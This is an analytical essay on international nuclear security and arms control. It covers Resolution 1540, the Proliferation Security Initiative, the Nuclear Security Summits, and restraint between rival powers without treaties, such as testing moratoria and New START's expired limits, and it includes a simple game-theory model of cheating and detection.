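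The first remedy was American money. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar took the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme through Congress in 1991, with up to $400 million for the first year. It paid for dismantling Soviet weapons and for fences, locks and accounting at sites holding nuclear material. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they had inherited. According to NTI's *Cooperative Risk Management and Reduction*, the United States and Russia together eliminated almost 800 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, much of it through a separate deal in which American power companies burned fuel diluted from Russian warheads. Nunn later co-founded NTI, so it is not a neutral judge of the programme. These efforts depended on host governments that wanted help, and most took place in the former Soviet Union. To reach other countries, governments tried a Security Council resolution,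 a group of states that worked together to stop suspicious shipments, and a series of summits.

### Resolution 1540 and the duty to pass laws

President George W. Bush asked the United Nations for a resolution in September 2003, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously the following April. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every member state when it finds a threat to peace. The resolution therefore needed no signatures or ratifications, and it also bound states outside the NPT.

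Resolution 1540 bars states from helping non-state actors (people or groups acting without a government's authority) to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. Each state must pass and enforce laws that forbid these actors to make, acquire, transport or use such weapons. It must also account for and guard the materials used to make them, police its borders and license exports. The resolution calls for "appropriate" and "effective" measures but defines neither term, so a state that copies a supplier club's whole export list and one that adds a paragraph to its penal code can both claim to have complied.

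Many governments objected to the way Resolution 1540 was made more than to its aim. The drafters of the UN Charter had mainly expected the Security Council to deal with particular crises, such as an invasion. With this resolution, the Council's 15 members were writing general rules for every state, with no end date. The Council had done this once before, in 2001, on terrorist finance. In the debate before the vote, India warned that this would upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan, then a Council member, also disputed the Council's right to legislate for the world. Critics added that the five permanent members were imposing duties concerning weapons that they themselves intended to keep.

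The sponsors replied that terrorists might not wait for a treaty, and that each state could still write its own laws. They also made concessions. One clause leaves rights and duties under the NPT and the other weapons treaties unchanged, and the United States dropped a reference to interdiction, the stopping and searching of shipments, at China's request. Pakistan then voted in favour. Talmon, in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), argued that the Council may lawfully legislate, but that its laws will succeed only if they reflect the general will of the states that must apply them. The objection has since weakened at the UN. In November 2022 the Council extended the mandate of the resolution's oversight committee to 2032 by consensus, as WorldECR reported in *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022).

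### What the 1540 Committee can see

The committee consists of the Council's 15 members, supported by a small group of experts. The resolution makes the laws compulsory but only requests the reports. It called on every state to report by 28 October 2004 on what it had done or planned to do, according to the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*.

The experts record what each state reports, along with what they find in published laws, in a table called a matrix. The matrix divides the resolution into separate requirements, such as a licence for exporting nuclear material, and shows whether the state has a law for each one, whether the law carries penalties, and where to find it. The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* describes these tables as an aid to implementation and not a tool for measuring compliance. A blank entry therefore has no formal consequence. The committee does not rule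 that a state is in breach, and the Council has never penalised a state for failing to pass the laws. The experts also learn little about enforcement from reading laws, since a state can pass every law required without training any customs officers.

According to the 1540 Committee, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent a first report by November 2025, the same number as in March 2023. The committee wrote again to the remaining eight in September 2025. States have submitted 539 first and additional reports in all, or about three per reporting state in two decades, and in one recent reporting period only two states added anything. The number of states with voluntary action plans, which set out their intended next steps, rose from 38 in early 2023 to 48 by the meeting recorded in the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*. At that meeting, the committee also reported 33 requests for assistance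 from 24 states.

Laws are a better measure of results than reports. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, records that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have export control legislation. Speakers at a regional forum in March 2026 presented this as considerable progress over the past decade, and it probably is. But five members, in a region full of busy ports, still had no such law 22 years after the Security Council made export controls compulsory, though some of them may control certain goods under their customs laws.

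Even a willing state can move slowly. Costa Rica held a first workshop on its national action plan in August 2025 and a second in April 2026. Germany paid for the second, which brought together more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions. Different officials handle plant safety, customs, ports, public health and criminal law, and someone has to persuade each of them that the subject deserves time. Companies can sometimes act faster. DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens every shipment, customer and vendor, including against sanctions lists. That screening would also apply to a parcel from a country with no export control law, but it depends on the accuracy of the lists and the sender's description of the goods.

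The committee is short of people. At its annual briefing in March 2026, the United States spoke for it as that month's Council president because members had not yet appointed a chair. Many members also called for filling the vacancies among the committee's experts, who are preparing a full review of the resolution for 2027. UNODA reports that 157 states have named a contact point, so the experts have someone to reach in most countries.

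### How states stop a suspicious shipment

In December 2002 Spanish sailors boarded the *So San*, a freighter in the Arabian Sea, and found North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. They could board because the ship was flying no flag. But no law prohibited Yemen from buying the missiles, and the United States let the ship continue.

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) was the American response to cases like this. Bush announced it in Kraków in May 2003, and by September the United States and ten other governments had agreed on its principles. Participants promise to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials, to share information about them quickly, and to strengthen their own laws for the purpose. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Proliferation Security Initiative and Interdiction Principles* (2003)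 limits every commitment to what national and international law allow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, the initiative has no secretariat, and 21 participants coordinate activities through a group of operational experts. A government joins by publicly endorsing the principles. Tonga became the 115th to do so in 2024, according to the US government's *Tonga Endorses the Proliferation Security Initiative*.

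The PSI creates no new law, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*, so each interdiction needs another legal basis. Suppose American intelligence suspects that a Liberian ship is carrying centrifuge parts across the Indian Ocean. On the high seas a ship is generally subject only to the state whose flag it flies, and suspicion of weapons smuggling does not entitle another country's navy to board it. The United States therefore has to ask Liberia for permission. Under a ship-boarding agreement the two countries signed in 2004, Liberia is taken to have consented if it does not reply within two hours. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 11 such agreements, which allow either party to board, search and detain ships registered in the other. Several are with small states that register large merchant fleets, such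 as Panama and the Marshall Islands. Where there is no agreement, officials can ask the owner to divert the ship to a friendly port, or wait for it to call at one, where customs officers can open the containers under national law.

Once inspectors have boarded a ship, they need a second legal basis to keep what they find: a state law that makes the shipment illegal. Resolution 1540 obliges states to pass such laws. The PSI thus relies on a binding resolution, although the word "interdiction", the PSI's own term for its work, had to be removed from the text. In 2017 the Security Council added more authority to act against North Korea. Resolution 2375 called on states to inspect suspect ships on the high seas with the flag state's consent, and Resolution 2397 required them to seize ships in their ports that they had reasonable grounds to believe were breaking the sanctions. PSI partners undertook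 in a joint statement to support the enforcement of both resolutions (Proliferation Security Initiative, 2018).

In May 2011 an American destroyer used one of the boarding agreements to approach the *Light*, a North Korean-crewed freighter that the United States suspected of carrying missile parts to Myanmar. Belize, where the ship was registered, gave permission to board, but the captain refused and the sailors did not force their way on. Some days later the ship turned round and went back to North Korea. Nobody outside saw the cargo, so the suspicion remains unproven. But the agreement gave the Americans a legal basis for stopping the shipment, or at least for pressing the ship to turn back. Spain's sailors had lacked a legal basis for keeping the *So San*'s missiles from Yemen.

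The Proliferation Security Initiative's coverage has a large gap in Asia. China, India, Indonesia and Pakistan have not endorsed its principles, and neither has Brazil, according to its *Endorsing States List* (2024). China borders North Korea, and Indonesia lies along some of the world's main shipping lanes. Indonesia has objected that the initiative threatens its sovereignty and the law of the sea. Endorsement is also a weak guide to what a government will do, since participants decide case by case whether to help.

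### Who deserves credit for the BBC China

The seizure that American officials cited most often took place in October 2003, a month after the principles appeared. The *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was carrying centrifuge parts from the Khan network to Libya. At Washington's request, the German government asked the owner to divert the ship. It sailed to Taranto, Italy, where inspectors removed the containers. Bush administration officials presented the seizure as a PSI success that had helped persuade Libya to give up its weapons programmes that December.

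*Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (Boese, 2005) reported that this was wrong. John Wolf, the State Department's senior nonproliferation official at the time, told Boese that the operation was separate from the PSI. The facts of the case support Wolf. Intelligence agencies had been working on the Khan network for years before the PSI existed, and the ship was stopped by a telephone call to its owner and a search in an Italian port, steps that Germany and Italy could already have taken before September 2003.

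The initiative's defenders can still make a more limited case. The United States, Britain, Germany and Italy were among the 11 founders, and their officials had just spent a summer discussing this kind of operation, which may have made the call to Berlin quicker. But close allies would probably have cooperated anyway, so the *BBC China* is poor evidence for the PSI, even if its founders deserve some credit. Libya had already opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, seven months before the seizure. The search also missed a container of centrifuge parts, which stayed on the ship and reached Libya in March 2004, when the Libyans reported it themselves.

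Better evidence would be a case where a government outside the usual circle of allies stopped a shipment it would otherwise have let pass. Such cases may exist. Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State, said in May 2005 that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in nine months, but she did not describe them. Governments have good reason for this secrecy, because smugglers could learn from the details how authorities found them, but it means outsiders can count only the initiative's activities. Of the arguments recorded by the Congressional Research Service, supporters seem right that exercises and boarding agreements have created an expectation of cooperation, and early critics seem right that nobody would be able to measure the initiative's effect.

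### Pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits

Interdiction happens after someone has obtained the goods. President Barack Obama turned to preventing theft in April 2009, when he promised in Prague to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A year later he brought 47 governments to Washington for the first Nuclear Security Summit. Three more followed, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

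The leaders' joint communiqués needed everyone's agreement and so committed no one to very much. National pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts", achieved more. A president or prime minister arrived with a promise that no other government had to approve, and expected to account for it to the same people two years later. In one of the largest pledges, Ukraine promised in April 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium. The last of about 234 kg left for Russia in March 2012, days before the Seoul summit. In return, the United States paid for a new research facility in Kharkiv. The timing suggests that the next summit served as a deadline.

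Governments kept most of these promises, by their own account. Cann, Davenport and Balza, in *The Nuclear Security Summit* (2012), counted 67 national commitments from 30 states at the first summit and found that about 80% were complete within two years. In 2016 the White House reported that states had made more than 260 commitments at the first three summits and carried out nearly three-quarters of them. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because each government chose its own promises, some promised things they were already doing, and a training seminar counted as much as the removal of a country's entire stock of uranium.

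Groups of states could also make joint pledges, which diplomats called "gift baskets". Any participant could sign one, and the others could not block it. The most ambitious came from the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea in 2014. Thirty-five of the 53 governments at the Hague summit pledged to meet the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations, which are otherwise only advisory, and to invite foreign experts to review their arrangements. Russia did not sign, and China and India joined only in 2016.

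The signatories then had the IAEA publish the pledge as an information circular, INFCIRC/869. The pledge remained non-binding, since an information circular is a document that the agency distributes to all its members at the request of some. But publication let states keep joining after the summits ended, because any IAEA member can subscribe by writing to the agency, including those Obama never invited. NTI continues to urge every state to do so, and to sign a similar circular on insider threats, INFCIRC/908. No inspector checks what subscribers to either circular do. A foreign review takes place only at the host's invitation, and the host decides how much of the result to publish.

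### Countries cleared and treaties ratified

The removal of material is easier to verify than a promise to guard it. The Arms Control Association's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* counts 15 countries that eliminated their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material during the summit years. NTI, which leaves out countries holding less than a kilogram, has lower figures that show how the pace changed:

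- Fifty-two countries had weapons-usable material in 1992, Nunn said when ExchangeMonitor reported on the 2016 index. By the first index, in January 2012, 32 had a kilogram or more, so roughly one country a year had dropped out, though the two counts may not use the same threshold.
- Over the next two years the figure fell to 25. NTI's *For Professors* names the seven countries as Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam.
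- Only Uzbekistan left the list in the two years after that, according to NTI's *As Final Head of State Nuclear Security Summit Approaches*.
- The number then reached 22, where it stands now. NTI reported in 2020 that no country had eliminated its stocks since 2016.

Removals sped up around the first two summits, but the summits explain at most part of that increase, and their end explains at most part of the later halt. The United States had been running a programme to retrieve such material since 2004. The easy cases were also running out. NTI notes that of the 22 countries left, nine have nuclear weapons programmes and most of the others face serious technical or political obstacles. The slowdown also began before the last summit.

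The other measurable result was wider ratification of an amendment to the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The convention is binding but originally dealt mostly with material in international transport. The amendment, agreed in 2005, also obliges parties to protect civilian material and facilities at home and to make sabotage a crime. It could not take effect until two-thirds of the parties had ratified it, and about 35 had done so when Obama first convened the leaders in 2010. Many governments then chose ratification as a house gift, and the amendment entered into force in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit, with just over 100 ratifications. Countries continued to ratify it after the summits ended, but more slowly. NTI found that ten countries of the Global South ratified between the 2020 and 2023 editions of the index. In the 2026 edition, 47 countries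 had still not done so.

Neither the convention nor most of the pledges covered military stocks. These made up 83% of the world's weapons-usable material in 2016, according to ExchangeMonitor.

### After the leaders stopped meeting

In late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea and the Western sanctions that followed, Russia announced that it would not attend the last summit, in 2016. Around the same time it ended most of its work with the United States under the threat reduction programmes. At the summit, the remaining participants handed plans for continuing the work to five bodies, including the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. But NTI was already warning that there was no forum to sustain the momentum.

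The Global Initiative shows the problem with that handover. It helped countries practise detecting stolen material and responding to an attack, and by the 2020s it had 89 members. The United States and Russia led it jointly, so it could not continue as before after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Romania set up a successor, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism. In *5 Data Points You Should Know*, NTI (2026) counts 63 members, which do not include Russia, China or India. Their absence makes the new forum easier to run, but they hold a large part of the world's nuclear material, so the forum covers less of what it was set up to protect.

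NTI's index, which scores countries on security rules, international commitments and the risks around them, allows a rough comparison over time. NTI reported that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points in 2023, the first decline since the index began. The United States and Russia, which hold 79% of the world's stock of this material, had larger falls in the 2026 edition. The South Korean broadcaster SBS gives the American score as 66 out of 100, down from 76, and the Russian score as 47, down from 54. NTI (2026) calls the American drop the largest ever for any country and attributes it mainly to the erosion of the independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator. It attributes the Russian drop to suspended cooperation and new production, which SBS puts at about 4,000 kg of weapons-usable material since 2023, enough for more than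 300 weapons.

NTI works from public information, so its scores measure rules and commitments better than they measure the alertness of guards. A ten-point fall in the American score does not mean that American uranium has become that much easier to steal. NTI's individual findings are more useful. Of the 50 countries and areas with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material, only 26 require employees to report suspicious behaviour and only 12 require annual cybersecurity assessments. No country has added a requirement for joint exercises between a site's guards and outside responders since 2023. In 2014, a few months after the summit in The Hague, an insider sabotaged a reactor at Doel in Belgium, causing about €30 million in damage. Belgian investigators spent seven years on the case but could not charge anyone. NTI also finds that 12 countries, some of them newcomers, have kept improving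 their own security and helped others to do the same.

### Speed, coverage, money and durability

| | Resolution 1540 | Proliferation Security Initiative | Nuclear Security Summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to agreement | Seven months | Three months | One year, from Prague to the first summit |
| Coverage | All 193 UN members; nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | 115 states in 2024; the same weapons, in transit | About 50 governments; mostly civilian nuclear material |
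| Who pays | The UN and donor governments | Each participant | Each government; the United States for many removals |
| Condition in 2026 | Mandate runs to 2032; posts vacant | Exercises continue | Ended in 2016 |

Governments agreed on Resolution 1540, the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) and the summit pledges quickly compared with the amendment to the physical protection convention, which took 11 years to enter into force. They saved time by leaving out what treaty negotiators usually argue over. The Security Council did not define an effective law, the PSI's founders did not ask anyone to give up a legal right, and the summit participants wrote their own promises. This left much of the work to national officials, and states without the money or interest did little of it.

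Money explains part of the difference in results. Ukraine's uranium left because the United States was ready to pay to remove it and to give Ukraine something in return. The summits also brought the IAEA's nuclear security office regular contributions and higher standing (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). Resolution 1540 has never had funds on that scale. A state that asks the committee for help is put in touch with possible donors, and UNODA says competition for their money is increasing.

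A measure's durability depends less on whether it is binding than on what it needs each year. The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) has needed very little to survive because its participants mostly hold exercises, which navies and customs services would want anyway. Its *PSI Statements and Press Releases* lists one in France as late as December 2025. Resolution 1540 remains law whether or not anyone chairs its committee. The summits needed the personal attention of some fifty leaders and ended when Obama left office. Yet the countries that shipped out their uranium have not acquired new stocks, and no government has withdrawn its ratification of the amended convention. The losses since 2016 have been in work that must be repeated every year, such as training guards, testing computer systems and keeping American and Russian specialists in contact.

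## Restraint between rival powers without a treaty in force

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) reviews past agreements and concludes that legal status seems to make little difference to whether arms control succeeds. Rivals are commonly thought to need a binding treaty with inspections because a government that limits its own weapons may fall behind a rival that does not, whereas guarding uranium against thieves benefits a government whatever others do. Lamberth and Scharre think states comply mainly because of reciprocity, the fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other.

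Lamberth and Scharre chose examples to illustrate the point. One of them, the Missile Technology Control Regime, is a group of exporters rather than an agreement between enemies. The nuclear powers' conduct since 1991 is a harder test, because they have at times limited their arsenals or testing with no treaty in force.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle rather than against distant cities, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make that a condition. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days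 later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. The two sides signed no common text and arranged no inspections.

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev acted without a treaty because they were in a hurry. Negotiators had needed nine years to produce the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed in July 1991. Tactical warheads are small and easy to hide, so a treaty on them would have been even harder to negotiate, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with thousands of them spread across its republics. By May 1992 Russia had brought them all back to its territory. The American stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads of all kinds in September 1991 to about 13,700 a year later, the steepest one-year drop in its history.

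Both governments also had their own reasons for these cuts. Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe, so American short-range missiles in Germany could now hit mainly countries that Washington no longer considered enemies. Gorbachev had to worry about who would end up with Soviet warheads. The initiatives therefore show that rivals can act quickly in parallel, but they are weaker evidence that reciprocity can make a state give up something it values.

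No one can establish whether Russia did everything it promised. Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said in 2004 that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its pledges. The Russian foreign ministry called the pledges a goodwill gesture rather than an obligation, and said it had carried out nearly all of them. Later American reports repeated the charge, citing warheads for the Russian army's missiles. Russia has never published an inventory that could settle the matter.

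The overall reduction is easier to see. Most outside estimates put the Soviet stock of tactical weapons in 1991 well above 10,000. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which tracks nuclear arsenals, put Russia's stock at about 1,794 in March 2026, according to a Russian translation in Topwar.ru's *Russia's Nuclear Arsenal in 2026* (2026). The US military estimates up to 2,000. The large increase that American commanders forecast around 2020 has not happened.

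### The halt in nuclear testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 179 parties but cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine have not, according to an Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Kommersant counts eight, leaving out Russia because it once ratified. Signatories have a general duty under international law not to defeat a treaty's purpose, but the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, which weakens that duty for the United States.

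Still, testing has almost stopped. States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India and Pakistan last tested in 1998, and North Korea has carried out all six tests since then. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. Russia, the United States and China now rely on national moratoria, and each could end its own simply by announcing it.

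Two earlier moratoria collapsed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a series of more than 50 explosions that it had already prepared. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but did not begin its own large atmospheric series until April 1962. In August 1985 Gorbachev halted Soviet tests unilaterally and invited the United States to follow. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after 18 months.

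Governments are much better at detecting nuclear tests now than they were in 1963. Seismologists then could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

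The test-ban treaty's organisation in Vienna has since built about nine-tenths of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories, even though the treaty is not in force. Seismic stations record the waves from an underground explosion, and analysts work out its location and depth from when the waves reach different stations. Explosions and earthquakes produce different mixtures of waves, because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. Other stations record low-frequency sound in the air and the oceans. Air samplers detect radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from a test site and confirm that an explosion was nuclear. More than 20 seismic stations recorded North Korea's first test, in October 2006, even though its yield was under a kiloton. About two weeks later, a sampler at Yellowknife in northern Canada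 picked up xenon that analysts traced to the test.

The network is less reliable at detecting very small explosions. A state can also muffle a test by conducting it in a large underground cavity, though Daley notes that specialists have long disputed how practical this is. The treaty provides for inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only once it is in force. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, and international inspectors cannot investigate on site.

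Trump made that accusation in October 2025, when he ordered the Pentagon to begin testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days the American energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin still asked his officials soon afterwards for proposals on resuming Russian tests, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). By mid-November 2026 neither country had announced a test explosion. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the IAEA, urged the nuclear powers that month to keep strictly to their moratoria and said Russia would respond proportionately to any test. He also said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out that testing would resume, according to Comănescu (2026), in *Nuclear Tensions Worldwide*.

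The three largest nuclear powers may have refrained from testing partly because they gain less from it than they once did. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 tests and now maintains its warheads with computer models and laboratory experiments. China has conducted fewer than 50, so a general return to testing would probably help it catch up. North Korea had no earlier tests to learn from, and it tested six times even though it knew others would detect the explosions. This fits Lamberth and Scharre's observation that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable.

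### The New START limits without inspectors

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with a limit of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the covered warheads. By early 2023 the two countries had conducted 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about the location and movement of weapons.

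This system ended in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was closing its sites to inspection, as TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026) records. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to keep to the limits. Both sides then stopped exchanging data. Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that a senior Russian diplomat said notices of missile tests would end too. Moscow clarified the next day that it would still give advance notice under a separate 1988 agreement, and Kommersant lists these notices among the commitments Russia said it would keep.

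Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. The American government reported no large increase after the suspension, but it could no longer confirm that Russia was staying within the limit. Outside estimates are not precise enough to settle the question either. FAS estimates that Russia had about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads in March 2026. About 200 of these were at bomber bases, and the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The remaining 1,596, on land-based and submarine missiles, would still exceed the limit by about 46. But researchers who work from satellite photographs have to assume how many warheads each missile carries, so they cannot reliably detect an excess that small.

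New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump never formally accepted. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. He objected that the treaty covered neither Russia's tactical weapons nor China's growing arsenal. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would observe the limits as long as it saw the United States doing so. The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026) also cites an Axios report that negotiators had discussed an informal six-month arrangement. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that any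 extension would have to be formal.

There is no public evidence that either side has since gone well beyond the old limits. According to the state broadcaster Vesti, Gennady Gatilov, the Russian envoy in Geneva, complained in July 2026 that the United States was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and convert some aircraft for nuclear use, but acknowledged that it had not spoken of directly increasing its warhead numbers. Putin said on 1 October that Russia was ready to return to talks. Nearly three weeks later his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no bilateral dialogue with the United States on the subject, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

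The limits thus seem to have held, at least roughly, for more than six years without inspections, more than three without exchanges of data, and nine months without a treaty. Nuclear forces take years to build, so nine months is a short time. Russia's modernisation is behind schedule, so Russia may not have been able to expand its forces much anyway. Loading stored warheads onto existing missiles would be quicker than building new ones. The treaty never limited stored warheads, and satellites are poorly suited to counting the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

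### Hotlines, naval rules and troop data

Rivals can also reduce danger without limiting weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct link in 1963. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1967, President Johnson told Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to help the *Liberty*, a US ship that Israeli forces had attacked, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake their purpose.

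The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to curb harassment between American and Soviet warships and aircraft. It required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. Naval officers from the two countries met every year to review complaints, mostly out of public view. Sean Lynn-Jones found in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that dangerous encounters became less common. The agreement did not stop deliberate ones. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to protest at their passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed.

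In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock. The centers transmitted missile-launch notices and later the thousands of messages that New START required. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centers' work to cyber incidents.

These are all confidence-building measures, voluntary exchanges of information or contact meant to reduce suspicion between rivals. The hotline, the naval rules and the centers each rested on a formal agreement between governments, although War on the Rocks describes such measures as non-binding. They probably lasted because they cost little and didn't require either side to give up a weapon. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a similar channel for AI incidents.

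Under the Vienna Document, a non-binding arrangement last revised in 2011, the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agree to exchange data on their armed forces every year, announce large exercises and accept some inspections. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedures to ask Russia to explain the troops massing at the border, and Russia did not answer. Russia invaded that month, and in 2023 it stopped supplying its data. The document did not restrain Russia, but War on the Rocks argues that departures from agreed behaviour can serve as early warning. Russia's silence in 2022 was such a warning.

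### An illustration of why detection matters

A simple example with invented numbers shows how restraint can hold without outside enforcement. Suppose two rivals choose in each period whether to limit their weapons. Each side gets 3 per period if both limit them and 1 if neither does. A side that cheats while the other holds back gets 5. The victim discovers the cheating after k periods and then permanently stops limiting its own weapons.

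Let d be the weight each side gives to the next period compared with the present one. If d is 0.8, a benefit next period counts 80% as much as the same benefit now. A government that expects to lose power soon would have a low d.

Permanent restraint is worth:

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d)

Cheating brings 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that:

5(1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + d^k / (1 − d)

Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, which simplifies to:

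d^k ≥ 0.5

| Periods before discovery (k) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

If cheating is discovered after one period, even fairly impatient governments will hold back. If discovery takes ten, only very patient ones will. The condition for restraint depends on how soon the other side finds out and on the payoff from cheating in the meantime, not on whether the promise is legally binding. If that payoff is 9 instead of 5, the condition becomes d^k ≥ 0.75, where d is the weight a government gives the next period relative to the current one and k is the number of periods before discovery. With discovery after three periods, d then has to be at least about 0.91.

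The testing moratorium comes close to the favourable case, since the monitoring network detects all but the smallest explosions within minutes or hours. Tactical nuclear weapons are the opposite case, because the United States still cannot verify what Russia kept after 1991. The formula suggests that restraint on these weapons should have failed unless cheating was worth little. It may well have been worth little, since both governments had reasons to get rid of most of these weapons anyway.

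### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes that the victim can catch up by racing. If a cheater could gain an irreversible lead, it might collect 5 in every period, and restraint would fail however patient the two sides were. Nuclear rivals have mostly not faced this problem because each can destroy the other many times over, so a few hundred extra warheads change little. Daley argues that detection is useful only if it comes early enough for the other side to respond, and that a state expecting a lasting lead would have no reason to accept monitoring. He thinks a large enough lead in frontier AI might last in this way.

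It also assumes that nobody makes a mistake. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides' restraint over bombing cities collapsed, as Lamberth and Scharre recount. In August 1997 American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test after a tremor near the Arctic test site of Novaya Zemlya. Further analysis placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, well away from the site, and the United States dropped the suspicion. If rivals responded to any alarm by racing permanently, a 5% chance of a false alarm in each period would end their restraint after 20 periods on average. Governments therefore need time to check alarms and some willingness to forgive, but both also help a cheater.

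Domestic law can also hold a government to its restraint. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American testing and restricted what could follow, although no treaty required it. Morrow found that democratic institutions make a state somewhat more likely to keep to a treaty after its enemy breaks it. This protection is limited in the United States, where presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties without a Senate vote, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

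The law also affects how quickly rivals discover cheating. In 1972 the first Soviet-American arms agreements forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide its weapons from them. New START added inspections, exchanges of data, and shared rules about what counted. Without such rules, rivals may not agree on whether someone has cheated. Even under New START, Russia claimed that the United States was 101 launchers and bombers over the limit because it had excluded weapons it described as converted, mainly 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026). But the treaty gave the two countries a commission in which to discuss the dispute.

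### The case for binding treaties

Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, argues that formal treaties still suit rivals who deeply distrust each other. He wants a new agreement between the United States and Russia to focus on inspections and information rather than numerical limits. The illustration supports him, because inspections shorten the time before discovery, while a limit that nobody can check does not. Since 2023 the two countries have had roughly the reverse of what he recommends, because they have kept to the numerical limits, as far as anyone can tell, but lost most of the means of checking them.

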